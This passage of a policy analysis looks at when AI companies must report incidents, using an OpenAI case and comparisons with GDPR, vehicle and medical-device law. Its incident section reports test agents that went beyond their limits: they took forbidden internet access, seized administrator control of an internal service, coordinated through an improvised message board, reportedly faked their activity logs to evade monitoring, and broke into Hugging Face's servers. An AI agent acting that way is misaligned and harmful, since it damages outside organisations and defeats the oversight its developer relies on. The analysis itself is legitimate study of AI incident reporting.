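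Lawmakers could vary the duty with the size of the developer. SB 53 already limits its framework requirement to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes requirements that increase with a developer's size. But a small company can train a dangerous model. A better compromise might require every frontier developer to read serious alerts and complaints, and only the largest to search for incidents. Any company that can pay for more than 10²⁶ operations of training can probably afford to read its serious alerts and complaints.

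The objection about data is harder to answer. Suppose a company's monitor checks 10 million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 10,000 false alarms. If each takes five minutes to review, the company needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days to review them all. A law that imputed knowledge of every flagged conversation would hold the company responsible for information it could not realistically review.

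The consumer product rule does not go that far, because it imputes only what a reasonable company would have known. Such a company would rank its alerts and read the most serious. If it reviewed the top 1%, it would read 100 a day, about one person's work. It could then defend having missed an incident that its monitor had ranked near the bottom, but not one that had been at the top for a week. Diamantis's sliding test would lead to much the same result.

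This answer assumes that a court can tell what a reasonable AI company does. Consumer product companies have handled complaints for decades, but frontier developers have had little time to establish common practices for reviewing a model's behaviour. A judge might compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework, but that would reward companies for promising little. A safer approach would be for a regulator to publish minimum standards for reading alerts and complaints, and to accept compliance as evidence of due care.

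Even a careful company cannot get some information. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot watch what people do with copies on their own computers, and a contract may prevent it from keeping a business customer's conversations. A duty to look would have to allow for those limits. The developer could still read complaints, follow public reports of misuse and investigate when a customer sent it evidence.

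## When warning signs amount to awareness

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Since late May, OpenAI staff had seen the models' agents (copies that carry out long tasks on their own) behave in ways nobody intended. How much the company knew before the break-in depends on which employees' knowledge counts as the company's and on what those employees could have concluded at the time.

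### What OpenAI saw, and when

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking for it on an internal service that other agents also used. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

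On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. They saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

Heavy agent activity took the service down late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and told its supplier about the flaw. OpenAI resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

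Agents regained internet access on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

On 19 July a further alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection that day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

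Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review was to cover only 7 to 13 July. Mission Local says it was to cover 26 June to 13 July, and adds that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated. Both periods exclude May, so the public has only OpenAI's word for what the internal team saw that month.

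### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident had not met SB 53's threshold. CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), also records Snow saying that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the preceding weeks and that the state knew of the recent incidents through voluntary disclosure. Snow did not explain which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

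Three of the definition's four parts require harm such as death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported any on that scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes evaluations only from this fourth part, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so KQED's report that the law excludes this kind of evaluation is too broad.

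Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did so to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the incident was arguably reportable. Legislators may have overlooked this possibility because of their background paper for the hearing. That paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion as reportable. OpenAI's witness said he could not yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification".

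If OES is right, it made no legal difference when OpenAI knew, because the event fell outside the definition of a reportable incident. By 20 July the company had strong evidence of what its models had done, enough to satisfy almost any knowledge standard, but no deadline began. New York's earlier trigger would not have started one even if it had been in force, because New York copied California's definition.

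The position in Europe is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models applies only once a model is on the market, and the research model that did most of the hacking never was. But the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. The duty might therefore have covered that part of the incident, although OpenAI was testing the model with its usual safeguards reduced.

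When no report was filed, officials have had to ask for information afterwards. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's.

### Which date would have started the clock

The vetoed SB 1047 used a wider definition than the law does, one that could cover a critical failure of a developer's controls even if nobody had been hurt. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

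Under such a definition, two events could have been reportable: the failure of OpenAI's controls, which began by late May, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. OpenAI could not have been aware of the break-in before it happened, however many warnings it had, but those warnings were direct evidence that its controls were failing.

Critics who cite very different delays are sometimes talking about different events. Rep. Casar's office correctly wrote in a congressional letter that the intrusion appears to have happened several days before OpenAI "became aware of it". Nguyen and colleagues count about nine weeks between OpenAI's first observation of a problem and its final shutdown of the models, which is a fair measure of how long the control failure lasted.

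The table gives the most plausible starting date for each trigger, assuming that both events were reportable.

| Trigger | Failure of OpenAI's controls | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the event | About 26 May | 20 July |
| Formal determination | None before the break-in | Possibly none by 10 August |
| Reasonable belief | 5 July at the latest | 20 July |
| Likely causal link to harm | Does not apply without harm | 20 July |
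| Imputed knowledge | 16 June at the latest | 11 July or soon after |

For the break-in, three of the triggers fall on the same day. OpenAI learned from the matching credentials both that the event had happened and that its models had probably caused it, without a long period of growing suspicion. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July. The five-day limit in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice would have ended on 25 July, if it covered this kind of breach, and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI made its public announcement before all of these dates.

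A determination trigger could have delayed the report much longer. Three weeks after OpenAI found the link, its witness could not offer a legal classification, so the reporting period might still not have begun.

Imputed knowledge gives the earliest date because OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the break-in. According to its technical report, the guardrails it uses for its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A regulator could argue that a careful company would have run similar guardrails while testing models for their hacking ability, and so would have known on or soon after 11 July. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, which is a good reason not to block the agents' actions but a poor reason not to monitor them.

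The choice of trigger makes a far bigger difference for the control failure. If seeing the event had been enough, California's 15 days would have run from about 26 May to 10 June. OpenAI's staff made decisions on 27 June and 7 July, but only about whether to keep running tests, so neither would have counted as a determination that a reportable incident had occurred.

The consumer product timetable described earlier would have allowed five working days for the May observation to reach management and ten more for an investigation. That period would have ended on 16 June, and a report would have been due a day later if a diligent investigation would have uncovered the message board and the internet access.

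Under the reasonable-belief trigger, the reporting period would have started no later than 5 July, when responders found that agents controlled the service. A report would then have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in. That could have given the state time to act, though it might not have prevented the break-in. Officials would have had to read the report quickly and persuade OpenAI to keep the tests off, and nobody yet had a particular reason to warn Hugging Face.

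### What staff could have known at the time

OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the failures were foreseeable. These judgements are easier to assess by going through the events date by date.

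The evidence from May is weaker than some accounts suggest. The Next Web writes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's report says the internal team saw forbidden internet access, but it does not establish that the team knew how the agents had got it or how widespread it was. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This now looks similar to what happened in July, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two were connected.

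On 27 June the responders had a fairly innocent explanation for the alert: agents in a hacking test were scanning a network, roughly as one would expect. But they had also found agents exchanging messages and moving through the network by an unintended route. Nguyen and colleagues describe the alert as "overridden" and report in the same entry that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The on-call staff probably did not have those totals that day, so the totals are little help in judging their decision.

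By then, the company's combined knowledge was more alarming than what any one group seems to have known. One team had seen agents reach the internet, and a month later another group saw agents coordinating and moving through the network. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although its own responders had identified the board on 27 June.

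Under a rule that counts every employee's knowledge, the leaders' ignorance would be no defence. If a law also combined what different employees knew, OpenAI would count as having known by 27 June that agents could coordinate, move through its network and sometimes reach the internet. Diamantis's sliding test would probably support combining the two observations, since both involved the same message board and the same company's research systems. The argument against combining them is that OpenAI runs so many agents that somebody would have had to pick out these two observations before anyone knew they mattered. Its witness told the California hearing that investigators were going through billions of agent actions.

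By 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service and created an account there that would let them return. They closed the hole and informed the supplier, much as a security team would for a software flaw, and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI now says that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That may explain why nobody treated it as a failure to control the models, but under a reasonable-belief trigger the company's choice of category would not matter.

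One way to check for hindsight bias is to imagine that the agents had never touched Hugging Face. The findings of 5 July would still look like a critical failure of controls. The May observation might look like a configuration mistake, and 27 June would be borderline. Under a wider definition, a regulator could therefore defend 5 July most easily as the date of awareness. An earlier date would depend on combining what separate teams knew or on treating them as knowing what they should have found out.

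Regulators could reduce disputes over awareness by listing in advance the signs that count. OpenAI is developing its own list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing another organisation's security controls. If a regulator published a similar list and treated a company as aware once an employee saw a listed behaviour, a court would not have to work out how worrying the behaviour seemed at the time. The May observation would probably have counted under such a list. The regulator would also receive more reports of behaviour that did not lead to an incident.

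Some companies had evidence of incidents they had not noticed. An Anthropic manager told the California hearing that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. If the trigger is actual knowledge, Anthropic's awareness began with that review, even though the logs already existed. A rule on imputed knowledge could set an earlier date, but only if a careful company would have checked sooner. That is easier to argue for tests run after 21 July, because by then every developer could read what had happened to OpenAI.

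Late disclosure alone does not show that a company withheld what it knew. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took too long to reveal it. Under a law that counts the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident, OpenAI would have been late only if it missed that deadline, and it could have learned of the access well after 18 June.

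### One death, three laws

The laws differ most when evidence about a single event builds up slowly. Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells an emergency dispatch system built on it. On 1 March an employee reads an alert that a caller has died after a long wait for an ambulance. On 4 March an engineer suspects that the model caused the delay. By 10 March the team thinks this is probable, and on 24 March the company formally determines that an incident occurred.

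We assume here that the death is reportable everywhere. This is a large assumption, because California and New York would normally count a single death only if it resulted from loss of control over the model or from tampering with its weights.

| Law | What starts the period | Starting date | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Suspicion of a causal link | 4 March | Immediately |
| EU, outer limit | Alert counts as awareness | 1 March | 11 March |
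| New York | Facts sufficient for reasonable belief | 10 March | 13 March |
| California | Alert counts as discovery | 1 March | 16 March |
| California | Discovery that the model probably caused the death | 10 March | 25 March |
| California | Discovery requires a determination | 24 March | 8 April |

The EU report is due first because, when someone has died, suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report. The outer limit of 11 March would matter mainly if nobody had suspected the model. If awareness also required some reason to connect the death to the system, the ten days would run from 4 March to 14 March, but the company would still have to report as soon as the engineer became suspicious.

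In California the deadline could fall anywhere from 16 March to 8 April. That 23-day range is longer than the reporting period. The earliest date is hard to defend if the definition requires the model to have caused the death, since on 1 March the company knew only that somebody had died. The latest date depends on a decision the company could postpone. Treating 10 March as the date of discovery, with a report due on 25 March, is a reasonable middle position.

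New York's date is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on when the company had enough facts. If the team ran new tests between 4 and 10 March and the results made the model's role probable, the report was due on 13 March. If the engineer already had all the relevant evidence on 4 March and the team spent six days discussing it, the report was due on 7 March. An investigator would need the team's test records to tell which happened.

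## How long a company may investigate before it reports

In the dispatch example, the company spent 4 to 10 March checking whether its model had delayed an ambulance. If the reporting period starts only after such a check, the authority receives a report based on better evidence but hears about the death up to six days later. During that time, the model may be delaying ambulances for other callers.

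The harm from waiting depends mostly on whether the system is still running. Suppose the engineer thinks on 4 March that there is a 30% chance the model is at fault, and that a faulty model would injure one caller a week across the cities that use it. Each week of waiting then leads to 0.3 injuries on average. If the company had switched the model off on 4 March, waiting would do much less harm, although other companies might still be using the same component.

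An early report that turns out to be wrong can also do harm. It takes up officials' time, and if the authority acts on it, ambulance services might have to return to a slower way of ranking calls. That is a good reason for the authority to check a report before ordering anything, but a weaker reason for the company not to report, because the authority can't check an incident it doesn't know about.

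### Investigating before the clock starts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must report a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national privacy regulators, considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). Before that, the controller may investigate briefly without counting as aware.

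Suppose a customer tells a company on Monday about a fake email that contains real details of their account. The company starts checking at once and on Wednesday finds that an intruder has reached its customer database. It becomes aware on Wednesday and must report by Saturday. If the customer had instead forwarded another person's records, which the company had sent them by mistake, the company would have been aware on Monday, because the evidence would already have been clear.

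The company needs this certainty only about the breach itself. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller loses a USB key containing unencrypted data and cannot tell whether anyone has read it. The controller is aware as soon as it realises the key is missing, because it has at least lost access to the data. It then uses the 72 hours to assess the risk to the people concerned.

The US consumer product rules normally allow ten working days for an investigation, but the EDPB guidelines set no number of days for a "short" one. The EDPB expects the company to start as soon as possible and, in all but exceptional cases, to finish soon after the first alert. If a company fails to act in time and a breach did occur, the regulator can treat this as a failure to report, which carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The securities rule's ban on unreasonable delay is similar,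 but it applies to the time a company takes to judge how important an attack is.

This design suits events that a company can confirm quickly. A company can often tell from a server log within hours that an intruder copied a file. In the original ambulance case, the company needed about six weeks after the engineer's finding to prove the cause. If an AI law required reasonable certainty about the cause, the "short" investigation could last for most of that time. The design would work better if the company had to be certain only that a patient was seriously ill and that the system had ranked the call as minor.

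### Investigating while the clock runs

The AI Act lets a provider report before it finishes investigating. Article 73(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows an incomplete initial report "where necessary to ensure timely reporting", followed by a complete one. On Thursday the ambulance provider could report that a patient was in intensive care, that its system had ranked the call as minor, and that a recent update had changed how it handled slow speakers. It could say it did not yet know whether the dispatcher had followed the ranking.

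After a provider reports an incident, Article 73(6) requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also cooperate with the authorities and inform them before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission. Engineers who want to see whether retraining removes the fault could also retrain a copy of the model and leave the original untouched.

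This safeguard is weak because it applies only after the provider has reported. A provider that overwrote the faulty version on Wednesday and reported on Thursday would not breach Article 73(6) on a literal reading. Yet restoring the previous version quickly may be the best way to protect callers. The provider should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before restoring the old one, and the law could require this as soon as the provider suspects an incident. Latham & Watkins already advises companies to plan how they will preserve evidence.

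Article 73(5) also sets no deadline for the complete report. A provider could meet the 15-day limit with an initial report of a few sentences and then take months to complete it, although an authority could argue that the provider was failing to investigate "without delay".

### The General Motors ignition switch

US vehicle safety law starts the reporting deadline only after a manufacturer determines that a defect is related to safety, and it lets the manufacturer report in stages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), Part 573 of the federal transport regulations, gives the manufacturer five working days from that determination to file its first report. This report must identify the manufacturer and the vehicles that may have the defect, and describe the defect and its risk. The manufacturer must send any other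 required information within five working days of confirming that it is accurate.

NHTSA has long defended the five-day limit on the ground that companies can report in stages. In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days because its computers could not produce some of the figures in five. Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied for the agency that the company could already send those figures later, so the rule did not need to change. But staged reporting does not help if a company never makes the determination that starts the five days.

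General Motors (GM) had evidence of a defective ignition switch for about 12 years before it told NHTSA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* gives the main dates:

- Before production began in 2002, GM's engineers knew that the switch could easily slip out of the "run" position. This could disable the front airbags, although the engineers did not yet make that connection.
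- In 2004 and 2005, drivers reported sudden stalls. GM decided that the switch was not a safety concern and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.
- By the spring of 2012, staff investigating airbag failures knew that the switch could cause them. They also knew of several fatal crashes in which it might have done so. Some supervisors and company lawyers knew this too.
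- In February 2014, about 20 months later, GM reported the defect.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the staff responsible delayed the recall until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem. They kept the investigation "offline", outside the process that normally led to a recall decision. GM admitted that it failed to disclose the defect and misled consumers. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company can abuse an investigation period than of how long an honest investigation takes.

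GM linked 13 deaths to the switch when it announced the recall. By December 2015, the fund that compensated victims had attributed 124 deaths and 275 injuries to it, according to CNNMoney (2015). The 124 deaths are all those the fund accepted, so they don't show how many resulted from the last 20 months of delay. But the gap between 13 and 124 is a reason not to let a company delay reporting until it has counted the victims.

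In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 2014, GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. That was about $16 per recalled vehicle. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit another $900 million to settle the criminal case, and the compensation fund paid out $594.5 million.

GM's reports also show that an incomplete first report can be useful. GM reported 619,122 vehicles on 7 February 2014, added 748,024 on 25 February and another 823,788 on 28 March, bringing the total to 2,190,934. The first report covered only 28% of that total, but waiting for the full figure would have delayed the recall of those first vehicles by another seven weeks.

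The order also prohibits GM from postponing a meeting on whether to recall vehicles on the grounds that it has not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a way to repair it. NHTSA made this commitment outlast the order's three-year term. AI laws with a determination trigger could adopt the same rule, which would stop a company from putting off its review because a failure is unexplained, though the company could still delay for other reasons.

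Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, said as NHTSA's acting head that there was "no such thing as an automaker overreacting to a safety defect". This claim is too strong as a general rule, since a mistaken recall costs money and may make owners less likely to respond to the next one. It is easier to defend when applied to a confidential report to an authority.

### Late reports about medical devices

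Under the US medical device rules, the 30 days a manufacturer has to report an event include the time it spends investigating. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how often manufacturers met that deadline. For each of 4,432,548 reports that FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date FDA received the report. The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

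| When FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group's announcement says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes reports without usable dates. About 600,000, or 16% of the reports with usable dates, were demonstrably late. The late reports concerned 1,004 deaths, 198,051 injuries and 401,442 malfunctions.

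Two-thirds of the late reports arrived after more than 180 days, which suggests that most were not late mainly because manufacturers needed a little longer to verify events. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so problems at a few companies explain much of the total. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD was late because it had overlooked events in its own files, and a longer investigation period would not have helped.

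Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest. Events involving complex devices may take longer to investigate, but a few companies with large backlogs could also produce this difference. Everhart and colleagues could not establish why manufacturers were late or how many patients the delays harmed. They also relied on dates manufacturers supplied, so a company that recorded a date later than the true one would appear to have reported on time.

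The authors argue that their results suggest companies can report on time. They recommend that FDA send warning letters and take further action against companies that do not comply. Their findings are clearer evidence for better enforcement than for any particular time limit.

### Why AI failures are harder to investigate

Many AI models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question once in a thousand times. An engineer who repeats the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the engineer must ask about 3,000 times. A company that tried only a few dozen times would usually miss the answer and could wrongly dismiss a complaint about it.

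If the law started the reporting clock only once the company had reproduced a failure, the clock might never start for rare failures. A saved transcript of the dangerous answer should be enough to start it. But an AI company can investigate some failures very quickly. If it still has the same model and input, it may be able to repeat a question 3,000 times in an hour, while a carmaker cannot stage 3,000 crashes. Failures by an agent that browsed the internet for hours are harder to reproduce, because the websites it visited may have changed.

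The model may have changed too. A provider that updates its system every week may receive a complaint about a version it no longer runs. If it built the system on another company's model, that company may have withdrawn the old version. The engineers could then test only the replacement, and a good result would be weak evidence about the version that caused the harm.

Routine deletion can destroy logs while a company investigates in good faith. Suppose the ambulance service deletes its recordings after 30 days, and the patient's family complains on day 25. The recording will be gone if the provider spends a week on preliminary checks before telling anyone, whereas a short report the next day would give the authority time to ask the ambulance service to keep it. The Commission could also recommend how long to keep such records in its guidance on monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027 according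 to the law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

With many AI systems, the harm happens at a customer's site. The provider has the model, but a customer such as an ambulance service knows what the dispatcher did and how long the patient waited. Data protection law has a useful rule for cases where one company sees an event and another must report it. A "processor", which handles data on behalf of a "controller", must notify the controller of a breach without undue delay and without first assessing the risk. In principle, the European Data Protection Board treats the controller as aware once the processor has informed it.

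That rule works because a processor can usually recognise a data breach in its own systems, whereas an ambulance service may not realise that software contributed to a delay. If the reporting period began only after the provider finished its investigation, a customer that was slow to send its records would delay the report. Under Article 73(5), the provider can instead report that it is waiting for the customer's records, and the authority can ask the customer for them directly.

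### Whether first reports are too thin to use

Staged reports remove much of the conflict between speed and accuracy, because a company can report early without claiming to know the cause. There is also no penalty for a false alarm like the one in the EDPB's example, in which a company reports a lost USB key, then finds it in its own offices and asks to have the notification amended.

The American experience with medical devices is less encouraging about how much authorities can learn from reports. The FDA considers each first report together with any later additions, but it cannot determine the cause of an event from the reporting system alone, according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Many reports omit details, and MedTech Dive notes that they often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical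 Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019. Some of the other devices may have been impossible to examine, for example because they were still inside patients.

A company may also never carry out the investigation it promised. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* describes a backlog of devices that manufacturers had not investigated during the pandemic, but could not determine how many remained. An AI law that accepts incomplete first reports therefore needs a deadline for the next report. Part 573 has such a deadline, but it runs from when the manufacturer confirms the missing information, so a manufacturer can delay the report by not confirming it. A fixed date would be safer, with a short progress report if the investigation is still under way.

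The first report should also contain enough for officials to act on. For an AI system, the company could give the version involved, the harm, whether and where the system was still running, and a list of the evidence it had saved. The ambulance provider could have supplied all of this by Thursday. The Commission's draft template has fields for much more, and Latham & Watkins call it "extensive". If companies treated every field as compulsory, they might wait to report until they could fill them all in, which would defeat the purpose of Article 73(5).

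Incomplete reports are a particular problem in the EU because the authority has only seven days to act after receiving a report. If the first report leaves out the cause, the authority may have to choose between restricting a system that works and leaving a dangerous one in use. Its best first step will often be to demand the missing facts and, if people are still at risk, to ask the provider to restore the previous version in the meantime.

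FDA received about 110,000 device reports a month during the period that Everhart and colleagues studied, too many for officials to discuss each one with the manufacturer. An AI authority that receives a few dozen reports a year can call the engineers, so a short first report would be much more useful to it than to FDA. Authorities in the EU may lose this advantage once high-risk systems are in wide use and every provider that suspects a link between its system and an incident sends a report.

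## Whether knowledge triggers discourage companies from looking

When a company has to report only the incidents it knows about, a developer that reads its logs carefully takes on reporting duties that a careless competitor avoids. If reports lead to official inquiries, lawsuits or the withdrawal of a product, the careful developer may end up worse off, and other companies may decide it is safer not to look for incidents.

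Whether a knowledge trigger discourages a company from looking for incidents depends on how much reporting one would harm the company, how likely outsiders are to expose it anyway, and how the law treats a company that should have known about it.

### A model of the decision to look

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. It treats looking as a purely financial decision.

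| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of looking | $0.2 million |
| p | Probability that there is an incident to find | 0.1 |
| S | Loss the company avoids by finding the incident early | $4 million |
| R | Cost of reporting, including everything that follows from the report | $10 million |
| q | Probability that outsiders expose an incident the company missed | 0.3 |
| F | Extra penalty for an incident the company should have known about | $0 or $20 million |

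A company that looks pays c whether or not it finds an incident, and R if it finds one, so its expected cost is c + pR, or $1.2 million. A company that does not look loses S whenever there is an incident, and with probability q it also pays R and the penalty for ignorance, F. Its expected cost is p[S + q(R + F)], which is $0.7 million without the penalty and $1.3 million with a penalty of $20 million, so the company looks only if there is a penalty.

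The same comparison can be written as a condition. Looking pays when

p[S − R(1 − q) + qF] > c.

The first term in the brackets is the loss the company avoids. The second is the reporting cost that looking adds, which is less than R because there was a 30% chance that outsiders would have exposed the incident and made the company pay R anyway. The third is the penalty it avoids, multiplied by the chance that it would have had to pay. With F = 0, the left side is −$0.3 million, so the company would not look even if looking were free. With F = 20, the left side is $0.3 million, which is more than the $0.2 million that looking costs.

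Without a reporting law, R and F would both be zero. The left side would then be $0.4 million, and the company would look for incidents to avoid its own losses. In this example, a law that requires the company to report only incidents it knows about causes it to stop looking for them.

The penalty has to be at least $16.7 million to reverse that. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first failure to report, or $3 million for a later one, would be far too small, and a developer that never learned enough facts for a reasonable belief would probably not owe it anyway. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, or €30 million for a company with sales of €1 billion, would be enough if an authority could impose it on a provider that had failed to notice an incident. Article 73 depends on awareness, so the provider could argue that it never had anything to report.

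The result is very sensitive to R, and $10 million may be much too high. The forms in California and New York are short, and the reports are confidential. If a report cost the company only $1 million in total, the left side would be $0.33 million with no penalty, and the company would look. Most of R comes from what happens after filing, such as questions from officials, a leak to the press or an order to stop using a model. Some of those costs should be counted only in part, because a company that finds a dangerous fault usually has to repair it whether or not it files a report.

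Another assumption in the model is that a search always finds the incident. If a search finds only half of incidents, and the company must pay the $20 million penalty whenever outsiders expose one it missed, looking costs $1.35 million on average and not looking still costs $1.3 million, so the company stops looking. If the law exempts a company that searched with reasonable care from the penalty, looking costs $1.05 million and is the better choice again. This favours the due-care standard in the US consumer product rules. A stricter rule that treated companies as knowing about every incident could weaken the incentive to look that it was meant to create.

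This calculation leaves out harm to other people. If an incident would cost strangers $50 million, and finding it early would prevent that loss, a search with a 10% chance of finding it is worth $5 million to them on average. The company has no financial reason to count that $5 million unless it expects to pay for the harm. Companies also rarely know p or q well enough to do the calculation. A safety team may want to look regardless, while a legal department that has just dealt with a painful inquiry may overestimate R.

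### Looking and staying silent

A company could also look for incidents, fix what it finds and tell nobody. This is illegal if the incident was reportable, but the company avoids the loss S, and it avoids R unless somebody exposes the incident. Suppose that the law adds a concealment penalty, G, to R if the incident is exposed, and that the chance of exposure is still 30%. The table gives the company's expected cost in millions of dollars.

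| Choice | F = 0, G = 5 | F = 0, G = 30 | F = 20, G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Look and report | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Look and conceal | 0.65 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Cheapest choice | Look and conceal | Do not look | Look and report |

When penalties are weak, the company looks for faults but conceals what it finds. Raising only the penalty for concealment makes things worse in one respect, because the company stops looking and nobody fixes the faults. The company looks and reports only when both penalties are high.

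Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find a similar trade-off. In their model, a firm can invest in learning about its product's quality and may be fined if an inspector catches it withholding what it learned. Stricter enforcement makes selective reporting less likely, but it also "crowds out information search", so the best enforcement policy may still allow some selective reporting.

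A legislature that raises fines for late or missing AI incident reports should also address companies that fail to look for incidents. California and New York have such fines but no general duty to monitor.

### What economists have proved about testing and disclosure

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a manufacturer can pay to learn how dangerous its product is and the law may require it to tell consumers what it learns. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that several earlier writers had found that firms have more reason to acquire information when they may keep it to themselves. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, analysed the case where testing is free, so a firm cannot be staying ignorant to save money. Polinsky and Shavell asked whether society could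 be better off if firms were allowed to stay silent, even though they would then hide bad news.

In their model, each firm starts out knowing only the range of harm its product might cause. It can pay to learn the exact figure, h. Consumers know the range too, but cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested. A firm that must disclose gains

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

from testing, where π(h) is its profit when consumers expect harm of h and E means the average. In words, this is the firm's average profit when consumers know the true harm, minus its profit when they assume average harm.

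A firm that may stay silent about its test results discloses only good news. It gains more from testing than a firm that must disclose, for two reasons. If the results are bad, it can stay silent, and consumers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested. If it does not test, it earns less than an untested firm would under mandatory disclosure, because consumers suspect that some silent firms are hiding bad results.

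To see how large the difference can be, suppose the harm per unit, h, is $0 or $8 with equal probability, and the firm's profit in millions of dollars is (10 − h)²/4, a formula that fits Polinsky and Shavell's case of linear demand.

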